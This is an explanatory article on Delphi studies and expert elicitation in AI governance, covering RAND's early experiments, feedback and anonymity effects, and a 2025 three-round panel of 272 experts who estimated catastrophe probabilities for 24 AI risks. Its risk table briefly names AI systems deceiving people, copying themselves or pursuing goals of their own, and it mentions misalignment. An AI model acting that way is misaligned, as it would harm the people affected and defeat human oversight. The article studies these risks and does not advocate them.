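# Delphi studies and other structured consensus methods among AI safety and governance experts

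## What a Delphi study is and why AI governance researchers use it

A Delphi study is a survey in which a chosen panel of experts answers the same questions two or more times. Between rounds, the organisers show the panel a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, without names, and panellists may then revise their answers. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, devised the method in the 1950s and 1960s, and health researchers later became its heaviest users. More recently, AI safety and governance researchers have used it to ask how likely particular harms are, which safety measures companies should adopt and how much risk is too much. It is one form of expert elicitation, which is any formal procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts where measurements are lacking.

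Definitions of the Delphi method vary. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, the standard handbook, deliberately define it only broadly, as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem. Reviews in health research, such as *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, usually list four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote the first published Delphi study in 1964, regards only anonymity and feedback as essential (Gordon 2016, *The Delphi Method*, a chapter in a handbook of futures research).

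### The procedure

Organisers begin by choosing the panel, which Gordon considers the key to the exercise. Panelists need to know the subject but, unlike respondents to an opinion poll, need not represent a larger population. Organisers find them through published work, recommendations from institutions and referrals from other experts. Each method has its own bias; for example, a literature search misses knowledgeable people who do not publish, and referrals can fill the panel with members of one clique. Gordon suggests listing the needed skills against the candidates' names in a grid to find gaps before sending invitations. Most panels have 15 to 35 members, though some have hundreds. A panel's answers do not predict what a larger population, or even a second panel, would say.

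The organisers then write the questions and test them, often with the help of a small group that suggests possible answers in free text. In the first round, panellists rate each item and give their reasons. The organisers compile the ratings, remove the names from the reasons and send both back to the panel. In this step, called controlled feedback, the organisers decide how much of each argument to include in the summary. In the next round, panellists answer again after seeing the group's answers, and may change their ratings.

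According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), organisers usually continue a Delphi study until the panel reaches consensus or opinions no longer change, which takes about two to four rounds. They judge consensus by a consensus rule, a numerical test such as "at least 80% chose 4 or 5". *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* recommends fixing the stopping conditions before collecting any data, just as experimenters fix their hypotheses and acceptable error rates in advance. Otherwise the organisers can end the study on whichever round suits them.

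### One panellist through three rounds

In an invented example, a panel of twenty people rates the statement "AI companies should let an outside team test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The organisers announce beforehand that there will be three rounds and that they will report consensus if at least 80% of the final ratings are 4 or 5. One panellist, Ruth, used to inspect chemical plants.

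| Round | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Share at 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 65% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 80% |

In round one, Ruth gives the statement a 2. She writes that outsiders with a few days of access will miss most problems and that their report will give false comfort.

The second questionnaire shows Ruth's own rating, a bar chart of the panel's ratings and a page of unsigned reasons. One panellist writes that a company has a commercial interest in passing its own product. Another points out that the statement doesn't specify how long the testers get, so poor access is a reason to demand better access rather than drop the test. Ruth thinks this is fair and raises her rating to 3. Five other panellists also raise theirs by one point.

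By round three, her rating of 3 is just below those of a group of fifteen. Nobody has added an argument that bears on her objection, but she moves to 4 anyway. No one else changes their rating, and the organisers report consensus. If she had stayed at 3, the study would have ended at 75% agreement, without consensus. Her first change came from an argument, but her second may have come from further thought, tiredness or reluctance to be the odd one out. The ratings look identical in each case, so the organisers could only tell which it was from a written reason for the change.

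### Surveys, committees and tournaments

If the organisers had asked this panel only once, they would have reported 65% and could not have known that part of the gap came from people reading "test" as "brief test". The best-known single-round example in this field is the 2023 survey of safety practices at AGI companies by Schuett and colleagues. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) Koessler and Schuett report that 98% of 51 experts in that survey agreed that such companies should assess risks before deploying a model. Asking once costs less, loses nobody between rounds, and keeps every answer independent of the others. Agreement among twenty people who haven't seen one another's answers is stronger evidence than the same agreement after two rounds of feedback.

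An open committee allows far more exchange than a Delphi study, since its members can question each other on the spot and write a joint text. But Gordon argues that in face-to-face meetings the loudest voice may beat the soundest argument, and that people are reluctant to abandon a stated opinion in front of their peers. The anonymity of a Delphi study addresses both problems but makes it harder to press a colleague on a weak point.

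In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to possible future events, and the organisers score them against the outcomes, which over time shows who forecasts well. Scoring requires questions that events eventually settle. Ruth's question isn't one of them, because no event will show that outside testing "should" have been compulsory. Most Delphi panels are not scored, and organisers choose members for what they know, without testing how well they predict.

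### Variants

A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out opposing positions on a policy question, not to produce agreement. Murray Turoff proposed this form in 1970 for questions that have no single correct answer. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used it with European specialists in AI policy. They followed Turoff's advice to recruit people from different camps, and for several statements about the future they asked separately how probable and how desirable each one was. A panellist could therefore rate citizen panels on AI as highly desirable but very unlikely. Such a study succeeds if it gives a clear account of who disagrees and why. The term covers varied designs, however, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that they departed from convention by letting new people join in the second round and by passing on only general findings from the first.

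A real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. Panellists answer on a website, immediately see the current group result and everyone's reasons, and can change their answers until the site closes. *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for neonatal sepsis* credits Gordon and Pease with introducing the method in 2006, although Linstone and Turoff were already using the name in 1975 for a computer-run version. The method saves weeks of waiting but gives panellists unequal feedback, because the first person to log in sees almost no answers while the last sees nearly the whole panel's, and early participants catch up only if they return.

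The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set out for conservation scientists in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For quantities, they also state how confident they are that the true value lies in the range. If an expert says 70% on ten similar questions, the ranges should contain the true value about seven times. The experts then see one another's figures and discuss them with a facilitator to clear up ambiguous wording and test the evidence, but they do not have to agree. Each gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.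 Hemming and colleagues restrict the protocol to questions of fact, not value judgements.

### Agreement, stability and accuracy

Agreement is how close together the panel's ratings are in a single round, while stability is how little the answers change between two successive rounds, whether or not people agree. For example, a panel split evenly between 1 and 5 is perfectly stable if it splits the same way a month later.

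Some researchers therefore stop once ratings are stable and measure consensus afterwards. In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, the organisers did this explicitly to avoid forcing a consensus and to leave room for lasting disagreement. They compared each panellist's ratings in successive rounds with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired scores have shifted in one direction. They called a statement stable when the p-value was above 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a shift at least that large more than one time in twenty. On Ruth's panel, six people moved up one point between rounds one and two and nobody moved down. If each move were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, so the panel was not yet stable. Only one person moved between rounds two and three, so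 the test would have ended the study. On a small panel, the test may find no significant shift simply because too few people answered.

Once the ratings were stable, the same researchers counted the panel as having reached consensus if the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. They then used the median, the middle rating, to see what the consensus was, because a panel can also agree that a proposal is bad. The ratings from Ruth's panel in round three meet this standard for consensus, but the same ratings would fail a rule that required more than 60% of the panel to choose the same score, since only ten of the twenty chose 4.

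Percentages can also mislead simply because participants skip a round. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, asked twelve health students to rate statements about teamwork over three rounds. Agreement with one statement went from 58% to 70% and back to 59%. Two students who disagreed with it had skipped the second round. The percentages correspond to seven people agreeing each time, out of twelve, then ten, then twelve.

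Neither agreement among panelists nor stability in their answers guarantees accuracy. The panel in Gordon's 1964 study correctly anticipated organ transplants and automated language translation, but by Gordon's later account it was badly wrong about controlled fusion power and a manned landing on Mars. Koessler and Schuett, drawing on earlier reviews, say that Delphi panels are usually more accurate than both the average individual and unstructured groups on known quantities and short-range forecasts. For long-range forecasts they found only one test, a thirty-year exercise about the American mental health profession, in which the panel judged 14 of 18 scenarios correctly. That result is encouraging but offers only slim support for forecasts about AI, which changes far faster.

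### Three kinds of question

Only some of the questions that organisers put to a panel have answers that can be judged for accuracy. One example is "Will an AI system help someone cause a mass poisoning by 2030?" The answer is a risk estimate, a judgement of how likely and how large a harm is, and events can prove it right or wrong. The answer to "Should companies pay for outside testing?" depends partly on facts, but also on costs, fairness and views about the proper role of government. Gordon warns that questions about what should be done may need different experts. People at the frontier of research may judge likelihood well, but technical training gives them no special authority on the moral and political side of desirability, and judging a policy also takes a sense of what is practicable.

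A risk threshold is a level of risk, capability or computing power at which a rule requires something to be done or stopped, such as the chance of catastrophe at which a company must stop. Applying one requires both a forecast and a value judgement, and a single rating can hide both. Suppose two panellists agree that a model is too dangerous to release. One puts the chance of disaster at 2% and would accept 1%; the other puts it at 20% and would accept 10%. Their estimates and their limits both differ tenfold, and they would disagree about releasing a new model whose risk they both put at 5%. Koessler and Schuett separate the two tasks. They recommend Delphi for risk analysis, which includes estimating how likely a harm is, and turn to other tools, such as grids of likelihood against consequence, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

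### Why the method appeals for AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, chose Delphi because data on many AI risks are scarce and the field changes quickly. No one can compute the frequency of AI-assisted pandemics from past cases, for example. But expert judgement is also hardest to check on the harms for which researchers have nothing else to rely on. Koessler and Schuett say that forecasting is especially difficult for unprecedented events and that nobody should take Delphi results at face value. Asking experts is quicker than waiting for accident statistics, but several rounds can take months, and the AI models may have changed by the time the results appear.

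Researchers also have few people to ask. Much of the relevant knowledge about new models is confidential. Koessler and Schuett note that outside experts may need access to it, and that companies may be unwilling to grant this even under non-disclosure agreements. A Delphi study suits these conditions better than a method that needs a large representative sample, because it can work with a few dozen people, remotely and without attributing their answers.

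Koessler and Schuett, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power, and "strongly recommended" three to AGI companies, including Delphi. They proposed that a company could describe a planned model to a panel before training it and ask which dangerous capabilities were likely to emerge, or ask before a release how competitors would respond. OpenAI had already asked professional forecasters about competitors' responses before launching GPT-4, and they predicted that delaying the release would ease competitive pressure. Large studies followed in 2025 and 2026, most notably one in which Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds.

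## What experiments show about feedback and anonymity in Delphi panels

Organisers show panellists one another's answers in the hope that they will correct their mistakes. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested this by asking panels for figures they could check and comparing the panels' answers with those of people who worked alone or talked face to face. After feedback, panellists' answers nearly always move closer together. They also tend to become more accurate, but accuracy improves less than agreement does, and in some experiments the answers got worse.

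### The first Delphi panel

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer ran the first application of the Delphi method at RAND in the early 1950s. According to *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018), a history of the method, logicians and mathematicians there were testing how well groups of experts could predict. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the aim of the work as obtaining the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

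A Delphi panel of seven specialists estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The panel answered five questionnaires, with feedback in between, and the range of estimates narrowed from 50–5,000 bombs to 167–360.

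Nobody could check the answer, and a panel that had converged on a shared mistake would have produced an equally narrow range. The exercise also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of several weeks' thought. It does show that specialists, and not only students, can converge on a question far outside anyone's experience.

### Dalkey's experiments with students

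In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues tested whether convergence brings people nearer the truth. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer several hundred questions that an almanac could settle, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. They worked in groups of 11 to 30 and usually answered twenty questions each, according to Dalkey (1969), a RAND report also called *The Delphi Method*. Between rounds they saw the group's median and its quartiles, the two values that mark off the middle half of the answers. Dalkey took the median as the group's answer and counted how often it moved towards the true figure.

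| What happened between the two answers | Median more accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback of median and quartiles (eleven groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| A half-hour wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

When the median changed after feedback, it improved 64% of the time, and none of the eleven groups had more medians worsen than improve. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than 1%. Even so, Dalkey called the gain "not particularly impressive". More than a third of the medians did not change, and nearly a quarter got worse. Many had been close to the truth from the start, so any change was likely to make them worse.

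Students who answered again without feedback did not improve, and Dalkey concluded that feedback caused the gain. Later experiments cast doubt on this. In their review *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) cite work from the 1980s by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and colleagues, in which groups that only reconsidered their answers did at least as well as groups that received feedback. If that is right, some of the improvement that organisers credit to the exchange of views comes from panellists reconsidering their own answers.

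Agreement also grew faster than accuracy. In Dalkey (1968), *Experiments in Group Prediction*, a wide initial spread of answers shrank steadily from round to round in most cases. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread, so agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error than in the first round. Dalkey judged that "too much convergence" had occurred. Readers therefore need the first-round ratings to tell whether a panel agreed before it saw the group's answers or only afterwards.

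### Written feedback against face-to-face discussion

Dalkey also compared anonymous questionnaires with meetings. He divided ten graduate students into two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. In the structured discussions, each group picked a leader at random, listed what its members knew, worked out several routes to an answer and then tried to agree. In the questionnaire sessions, the students sat in separate cubicles and answered four times. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. A fair coin would give 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about one time in eight, so this result alone is weak evidence that questionnaires are more accurate.

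In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before giving a last private estimate. Written feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. Dalkey also cited stronger evidence from a doctoral student named Campbell, who had graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that worked in whatever way they liked on 13 indices, and less accurate on two. The Delphi groups then met in person to discuss a few of the indices, and their answers got worse in seven of nine cases. When the other groups met, their answers improved in six of nine cases.

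Dalkey concluded that discussion more often than not makes a group's estimate less accurate. The data more strongly support a weaker claim, that discussion has no advantage over taking the median of private answers. Campbell's results also raise the possibility that the meeting did harm mainly because the Delphi groups had little left to gain.

### Rowe and Wright's tally

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments that compared the accuracy of Delphi groups with that of statistical groups, in which people answer separately and researchers average their answers. A single-round survey is one example of a statistical group. Delphi groups were more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties.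 Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured group methods.

The count of twelve studies for Delphi and two against is far more favourable than Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which dismissed the method as unvalidated before most of these studies existed. But the twelve results vary in strength. Rowe and Wright explain that only five of the studies reported a statistically significant rise in accuracy over rounds, and two of those five, both from Erffmeyer and colleagues, may be separate analyses of the same data. In five more, Delphi came out ahead more often than not or by a margin that did not reach significance. The remaining two favoured Delphi only under certain conditions. Of the two studies that went against Delphi, the 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues found that groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round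 averages on seven of eight items, and Boje and Murnighan's found that groups lost accuracy over rounds on three of four.

Counting studies this way also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. Rowe and Wright caution that the differences are not always big and may not justify the time and cost of extra rounds. They are more critical of how researchers ran the experiments. Most asked students almanac-style questions and fed back only averages, without the reasons that a full Delphi study would include. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, adds that the few validation studies often fail to describe their conditions. The tally is decent evidence that some form of repeated, structured questioning improves a group's estimates of checkable quantities, but weak evidence about any particular design.

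### Feedback that the researchers made up

Genuine feedback gives panellists both a number and some information about what other people know. Researchers can separate the two by reporting a number that the panel never produced. In 1971 Cyphert and Gant described a Delphi study about the goals of the University of Virginia's education school. The researchers told the panel that a goal with a low first-round score had scored high, and its rating then rose to well above average. Panellists' ratings also shifted towards invented figures in an experiment that Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer ran for a chapter in Linstone and Turoff's 1975 handbook.

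These numbers did not reflect any actual group opinion, so the shifts cannot have come from the other panellists' knowledge. But the shifts do not prove that people gave in to pressure, because a panellist who believes that forty well-informed colleagues rate a goal highly has some reason to reconsider. If a panel will follow a false summary, it may also follow a careless one, such as a bar chart that lumps "disagree" with "no opinion". Panellists cannot check the summary, because only the organisers see all the answers.

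### Who changes their answers

Dalkey described two pulls on a student's second answer, one towards the group's median and one towards the true answer. Both showed up in the data, but the median's pull was much stronger. The further an answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it. This relationship was almost linear up to about twice the distance between the median and the nearer quartile, and erratic beyond that.

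If students only moved towards the median, nobody would cross it and the median would not change. Dalkey explained the improvement partly by distinguishing holdouts, who keep their first answer, from swingers, who change theirs. In his data, the holdouts were on average closer to the truth in round one. When the swingers move towards the group, they also move towards the holdouts, and this shifts the group's average towards the truth.

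A made-up case shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose ten people estimate a quantity. Six holdouts average 110 and four swingers average 210, so the group mean is 150. After feedback, the swingers move halfway to the group mean, to 180 on average, and the group mean falls to 138. The error shrinks from 50 to 38 if the true figure is 100, but grows from 60 to 72 if it is 210. The organisers would see the same answers and report the same convergence in both cases.

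The main question is therefore whether panellists who hold firm usually know more. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996), the more accurate panellists did change their answers less over the rounds, and the group average shifted towards them. Another explanation is that people change their answers when they feel unsure. Scheibe and colleagues found that confident panellists changed less, but Rowe and Wright found no such pattern. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In Dalkey's groups, the correlation between students' ratings of their own confidence or competence and their accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65. Subgroups that he selected for high self-ratings were never more accurate than the full group. If confidence makes people hold firm, feedback will pull a panel towards its most confident members, including those who are wrong.

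A majority can also sway panellists when its members are no more confident or knowledgeable than the rest. Bolger, Wright and colleagues reported in 2011 that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on whether panellists changed their answers. The changes that matter for judging a Delphi result are therefore small ones like Ruth's move from 3 to 4 in the last section's example, made after the rest of the panel had settled and without a new argument.

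The spread can also narrow without anyone changing an answer, if the panellists who hold unusual views drop out.

### Bare statistics and written reasons

Panellists who see only the group's median can learn that their answers are unusual but not why. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early procedure in which the organisers invited people whose answers fell outside the middle half to defend or re-evaluate them. This brings out the arguments of dissenters, who might know something the others have missed. It also makes dissent more work than agreement, because panellists can avoid writing a defence by moving their answers a little closer to the middle.

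Dalkey's own tests of sharing reasons were discouraging. He asked one group of students to explain any answer outside the middle half, and fed back a summary of their reasons along with the median and quartiles. The reasons did not increase accuracy compared with a control group that received only the statistics. In his comparison with face-to-face discussion, where the questionnaire groups also exchanged reasons, answers were most accurate in round two and got worse afterwards. Dalkey thought these students were "piling opinion on opinion", and that hard information might work better. A year later, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, added a relevant fact to the feedback, and accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount. The same report tried to weaken the pull of the median by telling students only which percentile of the group they were in, so that they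 had no target figure to move towards. This brought no improvement over the usual feedback.

In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, by contrast, groups improved most when they saw panellists' reasons without any averages. Other groups saw means and medians or answered again with no feedback. Members of the groups that saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. Members of the other groups made larger changes that did not tend to make them more accurate. Rowe and Wright distinguish normative influence, which comes from what other people think, from informational influence, which comes from what other people know. Their results suggest that normative influence leads more people to change their forecasts, but that changes are more likely to be improvements when they come from informational influence.

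The feedback that improves answers most may move panellists least, so a strict consensus rule may favour the weaker kind of feedback. Rowe and Wright recommend giving panellists the average together with reasons from everyone, including those near the middle, because people can reach the same number for different reasons. This goes somewhat beyond their own experiment, in which the successful groups saw no averages. Best's 1974 study gives the recommendation some support, because groups that received reasons as well as averages made more accurate judgements than groups that received only averages. Rowe and Wright call their advice to collect reasons from all panellists tentative, and at the time nobody had compared it with collecting reasons only from those with extreme answers.

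The two sets of results may be compatible. When students estimate the number of telephones in Africa, the reasons they give are usually guesses too. The more a panellist's reason contains evidence that the others lack, the more it resembles the fact that Dalkey and his colleagues supplied.

### What anonymity removes and what it costs

Anonymity is supposed to keep loud voices and the fear of losing face from shaping a group's answer. Dalkey observed that how much people talk in a meeting has little to do with what they know. Anonymity could also matter a lot to AI researchers, because someone who has publicly argued that a danger is exaggerated can raise their estimate of it in round two without being identified.

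When a Delphi group is more accurate than a meeting, the reason may be that its members are anonymous, but it may also be that they write their answers, answer several times, receive a summary or never have to settle on a joint answer. The nominal group technique is a better comparison for judging the effect of anonymity, because it keeps most of the Delphi structure but has people discuss their estimates aloud between private first and final estimates. In Rowe and Wright's review, two studies found the nominal group technique more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. Hiding names therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy when the final answers are private. Rowe and Wright still prefer Delphi, largely because it is cheaper and the panellists don't have to be in the same place at the same time.

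Anonymity does not remove the pressure to agree with the majority, either, because panellists can still see the majority view in an anonymous bar chart. Rowe and Wright suspect that giving panellists averages alone may encourage the conformity that the Delphi method was meant to prevent.

Anonymity makes panellists less accountable, because nobody has to defend or explain a careless rating, though Dalkey praised it for letting them share responsibility, which he found refreshing and freeing. It also makes it harder for panellists to weigh each other's opinions. Rowe and Wright point out that members of real groups have some idea of their colleagues' strengths and weaknesses, and can accept or reject opinions accordingly. In a list of unsigned reasons about AI and biological weapons, a virologist's comment on laboratory work may look no different from a software engineer's guess about it.

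Panellists may also have to wait for the next round to question a claim. Khodyakov (2023) describes an attempt to solve this with ExpertLens, an online system from RAND. Panellists answer the questions, compare their answers with the group's results, discuss the results anonymously on moderated message boards, and then answer again. RAND researchers have used ExpertLens to help set a research agenda for suicide prevention in the United States and to identify ways of reducing domestic abuse in the US armed forces. The boards let panellists question a claim without knowing who made it. But they don't restore accountability, and the people who write most may have the most influence, as those who talk most can in an open meeting.

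### From students to specialists

Most panellists in these experiments knew little about the questions and had no stake in the answers. Rowe and Wright expect specialists to behave differently. Specialists have grounds for their estimates, so they should resist a bare median but give way to a good argument, whereas a student guessing the diameter of Jupiter may sensibly move to the average. If so, the experiments exaggerate how easily experts follow the crowd, and may understate how much they gain from one another's reasons. Rowe and Wright admit that the evidence for this is thin. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Students who forecast American football scores for Riggs in 1983 gained more from Delphi on the game they knew more about.

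Expertise therefore helps a panel only where the experts know something about the matter in question. Specialists who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, for example, know things about current models that others do not, and a Delphi study can spread that knowledge. For an unprecedented harm, such as a catastrophe caused by a system that nobody has yet built, it is unclear whether anyone has the relevant knowledge, or whether the panelists who stick to their answers are the ones who have it. Experts who have read the same few papers may also have little to teach each other. In a 1990 experiment, Sniezek gave all group members the same information, and Delphi brought no substantial gain. Rowe and Wright comment that there was no basis for one.

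The type of question also matters. Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi panels became better over rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would. Many questions about AI risk concern whether an event will happen. In Brockhoff's 1975 experiment, Delphi groups did better than discussion groups on almanac questions but worse on forecasts, though the forecasts may have been harder. Dalkey thought that short-range predictions behaved much like almanac questions, but he wanted better-controlled experiments to confirm it. Short-range predictions also differ greatly from judgements about risks that have never materialised.

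Questions about what companies or governments should do are even further from Dalkey's experiments, which all concerned facts. He thought it much less clear how to validate a Delphi study of values. He noted some evidence that when people state a personal value, in effect how they feel about a question, their answers hardly converge after feedback. A panel asked whether AI companies should pay for outside testing may therefore converge less than the laboratory results would suggest.

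## The 2025 study of 272 AI experts: design and findings

Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in a three-round Delphi study of AI risks. Saeri and colleagues, mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, organised the study. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how dangerous AI is as a whole. Saeri and colleagues wanted to compare individual risks so that governments and companies could decide which ones to deal with first.

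The study's questionnaire combined forecasts of how much harm each risk would do by 2030 with value judgements about who ought to address it.

### The questionnaire

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database in which Peter Slattery, one of the study's organisers, and others had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The 24 include toxic content, loss of privacy, unemployment, AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

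Panellists said which of these risks they had expertise in and rated only those, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they estimated its severity, rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to it, and rated how responsible each type of actor was for addressing it. They saw the group's ratings and reasons before the later rounds and could revise their answers. The only question that everyone answered about all 24 risks was which three worried them most.

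The severity scale had five levels, and the organisers described each level for ten kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
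| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Panellists divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was. Someone who expected modest damage from a risk but saw a small chance of disaster could record both beliefs, whereas a single rating of 3 would have left out the chance of disaster.

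They did this for each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no further AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### One expert's answer

Under business as usual, one anonymous panellist who researches fairness in AI put 70 points on substantial harm from discrimination, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophic harm. They wrote that biased systems for hiring, credit, insurance and criminal justice were spreading without adequate safeguards, and that whole groups of people might lose access to jobs, housing or health care.

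The expected severity of this answer is the average of the levels, weighted by the points: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. With mitigations such as bias audits and human oversight, the panellist put 60 points on substantial and 20 on severe. The panellist did not say in the comment where the other 20 points went. If they went to the two lowest levels, the expected severity would fall to between 2.8 and 3.0.

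Saeri and colleagues averaged such answers across everyone who rated a risk to get two main figures, a mean severity between 1 and 5 and a mean probability of a catastrophic outcome. For discrimination, this panellist contributed 3.3 to the mean severity and 0% to the mean probability. The organisers applied no consensus rule to the severity answers, so the panel may have disagreed widely about the published probabilities.

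### The estimates

The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were these:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
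| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems gain abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves, and that mass harm follows through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems as a result.

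The mean severities are too close to support a ranking. The top three are the same to two decimal places, and the fifth is only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. The chance of catastrophe varies more, because much of the severity score for false information came from the middle of the scale.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean chance of catastrophe of at least 10%, and the other six were between 5% and 10%. The count of 18 is uncertain because the interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the wording of the scale could move individual risks across the 10% mark. They call 10% a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold, although they also argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a risk of that size as intolerable.

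The intervals come from bootstrapping, in which researchers repeatedly resample the panel's answers at random and recompute the mean each time. They show how much the mean might have differed with a different panel of similar experts, not the range of opinions on the panel or the range in which the true risk lies.

Individual opinions varied much more widely than that interval. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation among answers of roughly 27 percentage points, more than the mean. Since nobody can answer below 0%, this suggests that many panellists were well under 21.5% and a minority were far above it. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as dangerous capabilities, misalignment and power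 centralisation.

The experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe. This is not the share of experts who expected a catastrophe, since the mean would be about the same if every expert had said 21.5% or if half had said 43% and half 0%. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) carried a headline stating that one in five thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The headline confused the mean with a share of experts, and it also described the wrong event, because the experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from such capabilities, not the chance that AI would acquire them. MIT's *Delphi findings*, on the project's own website, could also lead readers to mistake mean probabilities for shares of experts. It describes a bar chart as showing the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic",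 although nobody had to choose a level.

### What the panel expected from mitigations

Panellists expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. With these mitigations, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for competitive dynamics and for dangerous capabilities, and by eight points, to 9%, for misalignment. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

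The largest falls were among the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues suggest that panellists may think these risks are easier to reduce, that mitigations may already be under way, or that high numbers may have more room to fall. Their design can't separate these possibilities. Room to fall is probably not the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics started slightly below power centralisation but fell further, ending four points below it. The panellists' written comments suggest why. One thought companies could ease competition with a little coordination, for example by forming a mutual insurer and policing one another through it. Another thought power centralisation was especially hard to reduce because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

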